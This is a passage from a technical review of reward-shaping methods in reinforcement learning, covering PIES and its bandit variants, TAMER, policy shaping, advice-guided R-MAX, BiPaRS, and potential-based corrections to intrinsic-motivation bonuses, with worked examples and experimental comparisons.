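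Having two tables helps when the weight on the advice falls. An agent in the 20 by 20 grid that receives 1 in advice for every move right or down might settle into pushing against the right-hand wall, which is worth 100 in advice at γ = 0.99. If the agent had learned from the combined reward, its table would still hold that 100 after the advice was removed, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the value would take about 4,600 more pushes to fall to 1. A PIES agent stores the 100 in Φ, so it disappears from the score as soon as ξ is zero.

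Once the advice is gone, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner that starts from the current values of Q. PIES is therefore policy invariant in the limit, provided that Sarsa's usual conditions on exploration and the learning rate hold from that point on.

The values in Q can be poor at that point, because Sarsa's estimates reflect the actions the agent has been taking, including bad ones. Suppose an agent at a fork can take an exit worth 0.2 or enter a room with two doors, one worth 1 and the other −1. A bad adviser recommends the exit at the fork and the −1 door in the room. When the advice has faded, the agent may value the room at −1 because it always took that door.

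Even if the agent has now learned which door is right, the exit still scores higher. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the room rises above 0.2 only after nine more visits. At ε = 0.1, the agent enters the room by chance in one episode out of 20, so this takes about 180 episodes. If exploration has already stopped, the agent keeps taking the exit indefinitely.

With PIES, the agent thus eventually recovers from bad advice, but Behboudian and colleagues do not prove a limit on how long this takes. A designer could limit the delay by resetting Q and the exploration schedule when ξ reaches zero. Bad advice would then delay learning by at most the number of steps taken in the first C episodes, but the agent would also lose everything that good advice had helped it learn.

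### Experiments with PIES

Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on the tasks they had used for DPBA. They again chose the settings by the area under the learning curve, separately for each task and each kind of advice.

| Task and advice | Runs | γ | α | β | Best C | Values of C tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 grid, good | 50 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 50 | 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| 2 by 2 grid, bad | 50 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 5, 10, 20, 50 |
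| 20 by 20 grid, good | 50 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 100 | 50, 100, 200, 300 |
| Cart-pole, good | 30 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 200 | 50, 100, 200, 300 |

In the 2 by 2 grid, the agents found the optimal policy despite the bad expert. With the good expert they learned only slightly faster than plain Sarsa, because Sarsa needs just a few episodes there. The gains were clearer in the 20 by 20 grid and in cart-pole, where the corrected form of DPBA had not sped up learning. However, the ranges tried in each grid allow 64 combinations of settings for PIES and four for plain Sarsa, and those in cart-pole allow 100 for PIES and five for plain Sarsa.

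The evidence on bad advice comes only from the smallest grid, which is an easy test because the bad expert's reward of 1 per move is just above 0.91, the limit above which shuttling becomes worthwhile. PIES multiplies the advice by ξ, so once the estimates have settled, the bad expert can mislead the agent only while ξ is above 0.91. This lasts one episode at C = 5 and five episodes at C = 50. A real learner takes somewhat longer to recover, because its estimate for entering the goal starts at zero and has to grow.

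At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.02, and the same expert could mislead the agent for nearly all 50 episodes. The scale of the advice also matters. If the expert gave 10 per move instead of 1, the limit at γ = 0.3 would be 0.091, and the advice would dominate for 46 of the 50 episodes.

Good advice can also create loops. In the 20 by 20 grid, going straight to the goal earns about 32 in advice and 0.69 in task reward, while repeatedly pushing against a wall earns 100 in advice. Once an agent's value estimates have settled, the wall is the better choice whenever ξ is above about 0.01. With C = 100, this is true in every advised episode except the last. The agents still learned faster than plain Sarsa, so they cannot have spent much of their time in such loops. Random moves may have interrupted the loops before their estimated values grew large.

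### Choosing C without knowing the advice

The reported robustness depends partly on knowing how good the advice is. In the 2 by 2 grid, the best C was the smallest value tried (5) for the bad expert and the largest (50) for the good one. Behboudian and colleagues explain that a small C removes harmful advice sooner, while a large C keeps useful advice longer. A designer who knew the advice was bad would not use it at all, so a test of robustness should use the same C for both experts.

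Behboudian and colleagues later reported results for all four values of C. With the good expert, the choice of C made almost no difference. With the bad expert and C = 50, the agents still reached the optimal policy soon after the advice faded. A designer could therefore safely choose a small C in this grid. However, even good advice saved little time there, so the result doesn't show how much a small C would slow learning in a harder task. The only task they added was Mountain Car, where PIES again learned faster than Sarsa over 20 runs. The advice there was good, and they chose C from values between 200 and 500.

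The schedule also counts episodes rather than steps, and bad advice tends to make episodes longer. In the 20 by 20 grid, where an episode can last 10,000 steps, the 100 advised episodes could take anywhere from 3,800 to a million steps. Lowering ξ after a fixed number of steps would limit the agent's exposure to bad advice more firmly.

Another drawback of a single schedule for the whole task is that the agent must stop using all the advice at the same time, even when the advice is good in some states and bad in others. Satsangi and Behboudian's bandit-based versions of PIES use the agent's results to decide how far to follow the advice.

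### Earlier methods that bias the choice of action

*Heuristically accelerated Q-learning* (Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa, 2004) had already used advice only to choose actions. The agent runs Q-learning on the task reward and adds a heuristic function H(s, a) to the Q-values when it picks an action. H favours the actions that the designer recommends, and the program adjusts H as the Q-values change. The bonus only needs to be large enough to lift the recommended action above the others.

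Q-learning has an advantage over Sarsa here because it always uses the value of the best next action. In the fork example, once the agent has found the right door by exploring, every visit to the room raises the room's estimated value, even if the agent is still following the advice. Tabular Q-learning therefore converges to the correct values even if H never fades, provided the agent keeps trying every action, but the agent's behaviour stays biased until the designer removes H. Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa (2012), in *Heuristically accelerated reinforcement learning*, proved convergence for this class of algorithms and bounded the error in the estimated values. They also extended the approach to Sarsa(λ) and two related algorithms.

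Knox and Stone studied advice from people who watch an agent and signal approval or disapproval. Their TAMER system uses these signals to fit a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how a trainer would judge any action. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) compares eight ways to combine a finished model with Sarsa(λ). Knox and Stone already required the influence of Ĥ to shrink over time so that the optimal policies would stay the same. In methods with a decaying weight, they reduced the weight by 2% after each episode, which leaves about 13% of its initial value after 100 episodes.

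Four of the eight methods worked well. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) tested these four again on Mountain Car and cart-pole. The Mountain Car results cover at least 40 runs of 500 episodes, with models from two trainers. The table describes each method at its best weight w.

| Method | How it uses Ĥ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds wĤ to the reward | Beat Sarsa(λ) in Mountain Car but made no significant difference in cart-pole |
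| Q augmentation | Adds wĤ to Q when choosing actions and when updating Q | Beat Sarsa(λ) in both tasks |
| Action biasing | Adds wĤ to Q only when choosing actions | Beat Sarsa(λ) in both tasks, by more than Q augmentation |
| Control sharing | Takes the action that Ĥ rates highest with probability w, and otherwise chooses as usual | About as good as action biasing |

Action biasing and control sharing also did better than an agent that followed Ĥ alone, and they worked over a wider range of weights than the other two methods. Knox and Stone conclude that advice helps most when it directly affects action choice without changing the value updates. This supports the design of PIES, but they did not test deliberately misleading feedback.

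Action biasing is the closest of the four to PIES. The main difference is that Ĥ predicts the trainer's judgement of a single action, while Φ sums all future advice. Behboudian and colleagues argue that the sum is more general because it accounts for the long-term consequences of following the advice. Knox and Stone instead assume that a trainer has already considered those consequences when judging an action.

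The sum can do harm when the agent can keep receiving advice indefinitely. In the 20 by 20 grid, it gives pushing against a wall a value of up to 100, while entering the goal ends the advice. Under action biasing, moving right into the goal and pushing down against the bottom wall get the same bonus, so the agent favors the goal for its higher task value. Behboudian and colleagues did not include action biasing in their experiments, so it is unclear whether the sum is an improvement in practice.

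Control sharing avoids the problem of scale because its weight is a probability, so multiplying all the advice by ten does not change how the agent acts. It resembles the agent that followed its adviser in a random tenth of episodes on the ten-step lock, except that it decides at random at each step, rather than once per episode, whether to follow the advice.

Knox and Stone also let the trainer step in at any time during learning. The weight of Ĥ then depends on where the trainer has recently given feedback. The program describes each situation by a set of features and keeps a trace between 0 and 1 for each one. The traces of active features rise during training, and all traces decay when the trainer is inactive. The weight is proportional to the average trace of the currently active features, so advice about one part of a task can remain strong while the rest fades.

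Action biasing and control sharing both did better than Sarsa(λ) in both tasks, but with only three runs per condition, the differences were not statistically significant. Even in the least clear case, the agents earned almost twice as much reward. The traces record when feedback arrived but not whether it was right, so a trainer who kept giving bad feedback would keep the weight high.

### Policy shaping and the assumed reliability of feedback

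Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat feedback as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each approval or disapproval is correct with a fixed probability c. Suppose that an action is equally likely to be right or wrong before any feedback, and that it has since received Δ more approvals than disapprovals. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is right is

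c^Δ/(c^Δ + (1 − c)^Δ)

With c = 0.8, a lead of three approvals gives a probability of 98.5%. The agent multiplies such probabilities by those from its own value estimates and uses the results to choose actions. Unlike a bonus added to Q, this calculation does not depend on the scale of the rewards. Griffith and colleagues report that Advise can outperform earlier methods and works well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback.

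Occasional mistakes do little harm because later feedback outweighs them. An incorrect c is more serious. Suppose the trainer is right only 40% of the time but c is set to 80%. After 20 signals about the right action, the trainer has on average approved of it 8 times and disapproved 12 times, so Δ is −4. The formula then gives a probability of 1/257, or about 0.4%, that the action is right. More feedback of this kind lowers the probability further, and only the agent's own experience can correct the error.

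Setting c to 0.5 makes the program ignore the feedback, because the formula then gives 50% for every Δ. The designer therefore has to choose a c that reflects the quality of the advice, which is much the same problem as choosing C in PIES.

### Advice about where to explore

Advice can also determine what the agent explores first. *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, adds advice to R-MAX, an algorithm that learns a model of the task and treats every unknown move as if it gave the highest possible reward. In practice, this means R-MAX keeps planning a route to the nearest unknown move. The modified version plans a route to the unknown move that looks most promising according to the advice.

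The designer writes the advice in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, such as "eventually reach the key, and then eventually reach the door" or "never step on a nail". The program turns each statement into a small automaton, a set of stages that tracks how much of the advice the agent has followed. The program also needs a rough estimate of the number of steps from the agent to each object. The experiments used the horizontal plus vertical distance, ignoring walls.

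Using these estimates, the program ranks the unknown moves by how close they bring the agent to the next stage. It tries moves that seem to violate a "never" statement only when no other unknown move is within reach. The advice affects only the order in which the agent explores. In a task without randomness, one attempt reveals everything about a move, so the agent eventually has a complete model and can calculate an optimal policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the advice.

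The mechanism also suggests an explicit limit on the delay. A route through known states never needs to visit the same state twice. If the agent completes every route it plans, the number of steps spent exploring is therefore at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, whether the advice is good or bad. This limit is very loose, but a designer can calculate it beforehand, which is not possible with PIES. In the ten-step lock, planned exploration takes at most 38 episodes, even if bad advice puts the wrong moves first.

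The theorem doesn't cover tasks with random outcomes. In an earlier account of the method, *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues claimed convergence to a near-optimal policy in such tasks. The later paper describes this convergence only as expected and leaves it for further study.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested misleading advice in a 25 by 50 grid where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door. The reward was -1 for each step, -10 for stepping on a nail, and 1,000 for opening the door. When the advice was to visit every nail, the agent did badly at first but still converged to an optimal policy, judging by the median of 20 trials.

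Sensible advice also delayed finding the optimal policy, although it helped the agent find a good one sooner. When advised to get the key and then go to the door, the agent quickly found a route to the door, but this route ran over nails. The agent then took longer to find the best route than plain R-MAX, which explored nearby areas more systematically.

Advice made a larger difference on ten random maps, each with four rooms full of nails and deadly holes. Plain R-MAX never reached the last door within 50,000 steps. Neither did agents whose only advice was to collect keys and go to doors, because they always fell into a hole first. Agents did better when told to avoid nails and holes, and best when they received both kinds of advice.

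## Learning from results how far to trust the advice

A designer who uses policy invariant explicit shaping has to decide how long the advice should last without yet knowing whether it is good. The agent can get evidence about this during training by comparing the task return it earns with and without the advice. Some methods use this evidence to switch the advice on or off before each episode. Others use it to choose among several shaping rewards, or to learn a separate weight on the advice for each state and action.

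### A bandit in which one arm improves

Satsangi and Behboudian keep the two value tables of PIES, Q for the task and Φ for the advice, but drop the fading weight. Instead, the agent chooses one table before each episode and acts ε-greedily on it throughout. This choice is a two-armed bandit problem in which the reward for a pull is the episode's task return. The agent also learns from the episodes in which it follows the advice, so good advice can improve Q.

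Standard bandit rules are designed for arms whose average reward stays the same. An ε-greedy rule mostly picks the arm with the highest average so far. The UCB (upper confidence bound) rule adds a bonus of √(2 log M/m) to each arm's average, where M is the total number of pulls and m is the number for that arm, and picks the arm with the highest sum. Both rules underrate an agent that is still improving, because its average includes its earlier, worse results, so they can stay with a mediocre expert for a long time.

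Satsangi and Behboudian demonstrate this in a bandit without states. The expert arm gives an average reward of 0.5. The learner arm's reward starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 per pull to a ceiling of 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 or 0.95. With the highest ceiling, pulling the learner arm in all 1,000 episodes would give a total reward of about 904, compared with 500 for the expert arm. But while the expert arm has the higher average, ε-greedy selection with ε = 0.1 tries the learner arm only about 50 times in 1,000 episodes. By then the learner arm's reward has just reached 0.5 and its average is still about 0.25, so the expert arm remains the greedy choice. In the experiment, ε-greedy selection chose the expert arm more often at every ceiling.

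### Three rules for choosing an arm

Lazy PIES (LPIES) is the simplest of the proposed rules. It picks each arm with equal probability until the average return of the advice falls below that of the agent's own policy. It then drops the advice permanently, but it never drops the agent's own policy. In the earlier example with advice worth 0.6, the average return of the agent's own policy catches up after 625 episodes of practice, so LPIES drops the advice after about 1,250 episodes in total. It may drop the advice sooner if the agent also learns from the advised episodes.

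If advised episodes neither helped nor harmed Q, LPIES would at worst roughly double the number of episodes needed, as alternating does in the ten-step lock. Satsangi and Behboudian do not prove this limit, and bad advice can harm Q by leaving poor estimates in it, as in the fork example.

The other two rules try to predict future returns. They assume that an arm's expected return never falls as the agent pulls it more often, and that pulling one arm doesn't affect the other. Heidari, Kearns and Roth proved that, under these assumptions, the best plan is to pull the same arm in every episode. The program therefore has to work out which arm will earn more over all the remaining episodes. The second assumption fits shaping poorly, because good advice can teach the agent something only if advised episodes affect its own policy.

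Racing PIES (RPIES) fits a small neural network to the returns of each arm, with the number of pulls as input. The network's weights cannot be negative, which prevents it from predicting a decline. After each pull, the program forecasts the arm's average return over the remaining episodes. The upper bound for an arm with n pulls is the average of all its forecasts so far plus a margin of

√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

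where δ is the accepted probability of error. The lower bound is the arm's average past return minus the same margin, because future returns should be at least as high as past ones. RPIES picks both arms equally often until the upper bound for the advice is below the lower bound for the agent's own policy. It then drops the advice.

RPIES is more cautious than LPIES. In the example with advice worth 0.6, it needs about 820 episodes of each kind, or 1,640 in total, if δ = 0.05 and the forecasts for the advice are correct. The margin is also less reliable than the formula implies, because the formula requires independent samples and successive forecasts for an arm use mostly the same data. Satsangi and Behboudian list a better treatment of this uncertainty as future work.

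UCB-PIES (UPIES) uses the same forecasts but picks the arm with the highest average forecast plus the UCB bonus, so it can follow good advice in much more than half of the episodes, which LPIES and RPIES cannot do. In the bandit without states, UPIES found the better arm at all four ceilings. Without the restriction on the network's weights, it did worse at the higher ceilings because a few low returns in a row could make it predict a decline.

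### Tests with good, friendly and adversarial advice

Satsangi and Behboudian then tested the rules in a 20 by 20 grid. The agent earned 100 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step, and episodes lasted at most 2,000 steps. The "friendly" expert guided the agent to a nearer corner, where the episode ended with a reward of 5.

| Advice | Rewarded moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good | East and south, towards the goal | All three rules learned faster than Sarsa without advice |
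| Friendly but suboptimal | East, towards the smaller reward | UPIES found the optimal policy almost as fast as Sarsa without advice, and RPIES found it later |
| Adversarial | West and north, away from the goal | LPIES dropped the advice from the start, and UPIES and RPIES recovered after a short distraction |

An ε-greedy rule kept following the friendly expert. After step costs, that expert's route earns about 3, while the shortest route to the goal earns about 96. Adversarial advice is easier to recognize as bad, because an agent that never reaches a reward loses 200 per episode. The published comparison for the friendly expert, the harder test, does not include LPIES.

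The results also depended on the learner. Sarsa started with high values, which encourage it to try new actions, so it was likely to find the distant goal in its own episodes. A learner that explored less might keep getting less reward than the friendly expert, and then nothing would lead any of the three rules to drop the advice.

Tests with neural networks used only good advice. In cart-pole, the advice was a reward of 0.1 for choosing the same action as an expert, which was another DQN agent trained nearly to completion. All three rules sped up learning, and UPIES helped the most. In the video game Pong, Satsangi and Behboudian tested only UPIES, and the agent using it needed fewer episodes than the agent without advice. None of these comparisons included basic PIES, so they don't show how much the adaptive choice improves on a fixed schedule.

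Under all three rules, the agent accepts or rejects the advice for a whole episode. If an expert is right in half of the states and wrong in the others, the agent cannot follow the advice only where it is right. Satsangi and Behboudian suggest applying UPIES to each state and action instead.

### Choosing among several shaping rewards

A designer may have several candidate shaping rewards and not know which one works. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate policy for each candidate and measures all of them by task return. In each round, a selection rule picks which policy to train further. At the end, the program outputs the policy with the highest task return. A bad shaping reward cannot harm the policies trained on the other candidates, but the policies also don't share what they learn.

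Their theoretical analysis uses regret balancing. The program divides training so that all candidates accumulate about the same regret, meaning the task return lost compared with an optimal policy. A poor candidate reaches that level after little training, so it takes up few rounds. Suppose that the best candidate has received n rounds of training and lost d√n in total. With high probability, the regret of every candidate is then at most

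6d√(n + 1) + a term for noise in the measured returns

This resembles bounded slowdown, but measured in lost return. If the designer includes the task reward alone as a candidate and it proves best, each bad shaping reward adds at most about six times the loss from learning without advice, apart from the noise term.

The bound assumes that the best candidate has the highest cumulative return at every point in training and that its average return keeps rising. Friendly but suboptimal advice violates the first condition because it is ahead early and falls behind later. In *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan (2020) present a method that needs an upper bound on the regret of the best learning algorithm, and they prove that, in general, no method can achieve near-optimal regret without such knowledge.

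On simulated control tasks with a fixed amount of experience, Zhang and colleagues report that their method performed 56% better on average than methods such as Eureka, which repeatedly has a language model write reward functions and tests them. The selected rewards were about as good as those designed by experts, and finding them took up to eight times less computation.

### Learning a weight for each state and action

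Hu and colleagues, in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the agent use one part of the advice and reject another. Their method, BiPaRS, trains the policy on the reward

r(s, a) + z(s, a)f(s, a)

where f is the designer's shaping reward and z is a weight computed by a neural network. The weight can be negative, which turns a bonus into a penalty. This is a bi-level problem. The lower level looks for the policy with the highest shaped return, and the upper level looks for weights that lead the lower level to a policy with a high task return.

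If φ stands for the parameters of the weight network and J for the task return, the upper level follows the gradient

∇_φ J = E[∇_φ log π(a | s) × Q^π(s, a)]

where Q^π is the action value in the original task. If a change in φ would make actions with high task values more likely, the program makes that change. The difficulty is that φ affects the policy π only through training, so the program cannot calculate ∇_φ log π directly. Hu and colleagues propose three approximations.

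- Explicit mapping gives the weights to the policy network as an extra input. The program can then calculate how the action probabilities respond to the weights.
- Meta-gradient learning differentiates the latest policy update. The update contains the shaped rewards, and therefore the weights, so the program can calculate how slightly different weights would have changed the new policy.
- Incremental meta-gradient learning also includes the effect of the weights on earlier updates. It is much more expensive, and for a humanoid robot Hu and colleagues had to use a smaller policy network and leave out one term.

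A single decision shows how the gradient corrects bad advice. Suppose the right action gives a task reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0, while the adviser pays 1 for the wrong one. The policy picks the right action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With learning rate α, an average update raises the policy parameter θ by

αp(1 − p)(1 − z)

A higher weight z therefore slows or reverses the agent's progress towards the right action. For a small α, the derivative of the task return with respect to z is about −α[p(1 − p)]². Because this is negative, the upper level lowers z and can push it below zero, where the advice penalizes the wrong action.

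The size of this derivative depends on how much the advice has already influenced the policy. At p = 0.5 it is −0.0625α, but at p = 0.01 it is only about −0.0001α, more than 600 times smaller. If the agent adopts the bad advice before the weight has changed much, the correction becomes very slow. Sparse rewards delay it further, because the upper level cannot learn until the agent has earned some task reward.

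### What the upper level can guarantee

Setting every weight to zero restores the original task, so if both levels found the best solution, the agent would have an optimal policy for that task even with bad advice. Gradient methods are not guaranteed to find the best solution, and Hu and colleagues do not prove policy invariance.

The bi-level problem also needs a condition on ties between optimal policies. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which lists reward shaping among its applications, requires the shaped task to have either one optimal policy or several with the same task return. Otherwise the task return depends on which optimal policy the lower level finds. In the four-cell grid, a weight of 0.91 on the bad expert's bonus breaks this condition, because shuttling, which has a task return of 0, then ties in shaped return with going to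 the goal, which has a task return of 1.

The meta-gradient can also be short-sighted, because it measures how the weights affected the policy updates made so far. In Satsangi and Behboudian's grid, an agent that has not found the goal can raise its return from −200 to about 3 by following the friendly expert. This gain could lead the upper level to increase the weight on that advice. Satsangi and Behboudian argue that earlier adaptive methods, including this one, would fail in their two-armed bandit because the methods do not account for future improvement, but they did not test this method there.

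### Tests with harmful shaping rewards

Hu and colleagues tested BiPaRS in cart-pole, with PPO as the learner and 20 runs per method. The task reward was −1 for dropping the pole and 0 otherwise. The helpful shaping reward gave 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole leaned. All weights started at 1 and stayed positive with this shaping reward. In one version of the task, the average weights rose to 1.5 with meta-gradient learning and 1.8 with its incremental form.

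One test then used a harmful shaping reward that penalized the agent by 0.1 whenever the pole moved closer to upright. Another used random shaping rewards between −1 and 1. The table shows how many steps, out of a possible 200, the agents eventually kept the pole up.

| Learner and shaping reward | Continuous actions | Two discrete actions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without shaping | About 180 | About 170 |
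| Harmful reward, both meta-gradient versions | About 180 | Above 170 |
| Random rewards, best version of BiPaRS | About 170 | 150 |

With the harmful reward and continuous actions, explicit mapping reached only 130. Agents that received the harmful reward directly or through DPBA did badly throughout training. The BiPaRS weights became negative, which in effect turned the harmful reward into good advice. When Hu and colleagues reused these weights to train new policies, the agents learned faster than in the first test and did better than PPO without shaping.

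This kind of bad advice is unusually easy to correct. The harmful reward is essentially the helpful one with its sign reversed, so a weight of −1 everywhere restores the good advice. With both the helpful and the harmful reward, agents that used a single weight for the whole task learned faster and better than all three versions of BiPaRS. Random rewards contain no good advice to recover, and with discrete actions the agents that received them ended up performing worse than PPO without shaping.

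State-dependent weights were more useful when the advice was only partly wrong. In another test, the agent earned 0.1 for correcting a lean to the right and lost 0.1 for correcting a lean to the left. BiPaRS did best, and the single weight did worse than in the simpler tests. The learned weights varied considerably with the cart's position and the pole's angle.

Hu and colleagues chose the learning rate for the weights knowing how good the advice was. They used 10⁻⁵ with the helpful reward and 5 × 10⁻⁴ with the harmful and random ones, so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is cannot choose between these rates, which differ by a factor of 50, just as a user of PIES cannot choose the best C. For the harmful reward, the published comparison shows only the level that PPO eventually reached without shaping, so it doesn't measure how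 long the bad advice delayed learning.

The tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, used five robots and a shaping reward that conflicted with the task. The robots earned task reward for moving well, while the shaping reward was

f = w(0.25 − average force on the joints)

with w between 10 and 100 to match the scale of the task reward. It favoured weak movements, which would probably lead to a suboptimal policy. Over ten runs with a one-legged hopping robot, both meta-gradient versions did far better than the other methods, which included adding f directly and DPBA. They first reduced the force and later increased it again, which suggests that the weights changed after the weaker movements had lowered the task return. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that f made learning harder and that their results may fall short of the best published ones.

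### Selection by return and exact invariance

Other methods adapt the shaping reward to the task return without relying on fixed advice. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) trains a second agent that builds a shaping reward from scratch and adds it only in selected states. Because this method takes no advice, it avoids the risk of bad advice but cannot benefit from good advice.

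Bahrpeyma also describes Reward Training Wheels, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues in which a teacher program adjusts the weights of several auxiliary rewards as the agent improves. It outperformed hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and with a real off-road vehicle. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) applies a bi-level approach to language models, spreading the reward for a whole response over its tokens. It searches for the best weights by trial, so it doesn't need a gradient through training. Neither Bahrpeyma's account of Reward Training Wheels nor the description of the token weights includes a test with deliberately wrong advice.

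In his 2026 review, Bahrpeyma finds no additive method that both selects its shaping reward by measured return and preserves the optimal policies exactly. Six of the 21 methods he counts adjust the shaping reward according to return. One of them, the game of two partners, has a proof of convergence, and the other five, including BiPaRS, have none. Bandit PIES is not in the count because it adds nothing to the reward.

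He cautions that this describes the methods he chose to review and does not prove that the two properties are incompatible. He did not search systematically, so he may have missed a method that combines them. He suggests that the gap arises because a program that selects shaping rewards by their effect on return does not favor potential-based ones. He also warns that return is noisy, since two training runs with the same shaping reward can end very differently.

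In principle, a designer could combine the two properties by adjusting a potential instead of an arbitrary reward. Suppose the program multiplies a potential Φ by a single weight w and changes w only between episodes, according to the returns it has measured. Within each episode, the shaping reward is then ordinary PBRS with the potential wΦ, so the optimal policies stay the same. If w changes during an episode, Bahrpeyma's formula keeps the terms cancelling:

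F = γw_(k+1)Φ(s′) − w_kΦ(s)

As in Devlin and Kudenko's formula, each state keeps the weight that applied when the agent arrived there. The program could then switch off a potential that was slowing the agent down. But the designer would again have to express the advice as a potential, and a single weight could not separate the good parts of the advice from the bad. Multiplying the shaping reward by a separate weight for each state and action, as BiPaRS does, would generally stop it from being potential-based.

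## Exploration bonuses corrected to preserve the optimal policy

Many learning programs generate their own shaping rewards instead of taking them from an adviser. They add a bonus for novelty, such as entering a rarely visited state, so that the agent keeps exploring when the task reward is sparse. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation. These bonuses are not potential-based, and they can change the optimal policy just as arbitrary advice can. A correction that works for any bonus should therefore also work for most advice.

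One simple bonus gives the agent α/n on its nth visit to a state in an episode. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* calculates when this bonus makes it better to wait near a goal with reward 1 than to reach it immediately. After n visits to a state, waiting there one more step adds a bonus of α/(n + 1) but lowers the goal's discounted value by 1 − γ. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting increases the agent's return until it has visited the same state four times.

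A more elaborate bonus, random network distillation (RND), trains a neural network to predict the output of a fixed random network and rewards the agent for the prediction error. The error is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent revisits them. Other bonuses reward the agent when it cannot predict what happens next, which can trap it in front of a screen that shows random images. This is known as the noisy TV problem.

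### Returning the bonus at the end of the episode

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, let the agent collect its bonuses as usual and take them all back on the last step. Their method is potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). If an episode has steps 0 to N − 1 and F_t is the bonus at step t, the corrected bonus is F_t on every step but the last, where it is

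−[F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ]

The powers of γ offset discounting, so the corrected bonuses have a discounted total of zero over the episode. From any step t onwards, their discounted total is minus that of the bonuses already received, scaled up to step t. The agent's current choice cannot change this amount, so the bonuses do not affect which action is best. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on later actions, which excludes empowerment, a bonus for states where the agent's future actions would have a large influence.

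Laud and DeJong wanted shaping to reveal the right action within a few steps. PBIM instead relies on a long delay between the bonus and its deduction, because the bonus encourages exploration only until the agent learns to expect the deduction. However, if the bonuses are mostly positive, deducting them at the last step causes a large loss, and the agent may learn to avoid states it reaches late in an episode, such as those near the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalized version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus before the final deduction.

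### Matching each bonus with a later deduction

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends PBIM to generalized reward matching (GRM), which can take a bonus back at any later step or spread the deduction over several steps. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that the program deducts at step t. The corrected bonus at step t is

F′_t = F_t − Σ m(t, i) F_i/γ^(t−i)

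where the sum covers all steps i up to t. The matching function must meet two conditions:

- The shares of each bonus add up to 1 by the end of the episode.
- The program never deducts a bonus before the agent has received it.

Suppose an episode has three steps with bonuses of 4, 2 and 6, and γ = 0.5. The table compares deducting each bonus one step later with PBIM's single deduction at the end.

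| Step | Original bonus | Deduction one step later | Deduction at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 − 4/0.5 = −6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | −2/0.5 = −4 | −4/0.25 − 2/0.5 = −20 |
| Discounted total | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus of 6 disappears immediately in both cases because there are no later steps. The paper's experiments use delays of D = 1 and D = 10 steps. The paper's matching function for a delay of D leaves one bonus unmatched, but its reward formula for the same rule is correct.

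The paper also proves that GRM can produce every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies, and no others, if the potential may depend on the agent's whole history.

That dependence on history matters for learners without memory. With D = 1, the corrected bonus is F_t − F_(t−1)/γ, which is look-back advice with the bonus as its potential, so such a learner could settle on the wrong action, as in the earlier example with two doors. Bahrpeyma notes more generally that if a potential depends on the learner's own parameters or training data, invariance is guaranteed only for an enlarged task whose state includes them, not for the original task.

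### Results in grids

The main grid test was DoorKey, in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent used PPO with a memory layer and trained for 10 million steps with the α/n bonus. The table shows results for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the setting in which the bonus most often changes the best action.

| Bonus | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode at the end |
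|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 635 |
| Uncorrected | 6.07 million | 62 |
| PBIM | Did not converge | 635 |
| PBIM, normalized | 1.26 million | 51 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.86 million | 36 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalized | 1.67 million | 38 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.18 million | 38 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalized | 1.19 million | 38 |

The uncorrected bonus helped the agent find the goal, but the agent took more steps than necessary. With GRM, it reached the goal without the extra steps. Normalized PBIM preserves the optimal policies in theory and converged quickly, but the agent still took about 15 more steps than necessary. Each row appears to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the task, so chance may explain some of the differences.

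In the experiment with a weaker bonus and γ = 0.99, the agent trained without the bonus also solved the task, and its final episodes were the shortest. It needed 2.95 million steps to converge, compared with 1.46 million with the uncorrected bonus and 1.67 million with normalized PBIM. In this experiment, the correction slowed convergence a little but slightly improved the final policy.

Forbes and colleagues also gave a Q-learning agent an RND bonus in a small grid where it must walk along a cliff. They chose this bonus partly because it was bad for such a small task. Agents with the uncorrected bonus or unnormalized PBIM did not learn to reach the goal, while agents with normalized PBIM did as well as those with no bonus. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* reports a later version of this test, in which only the agents without a bonus and those using GRM with D = 1 took the shortest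 route in all ten runs.

Results on a longer cliff differed between the two papers. In the first, agents trained with normalized PBIM earned more reward than agents trained without a bonus, though no agent learned a stable route. In the second, which lists nearly the same settings, most agents came close to the best possible return, including those without a bonus.

### Adjusting the bonus with value estimates

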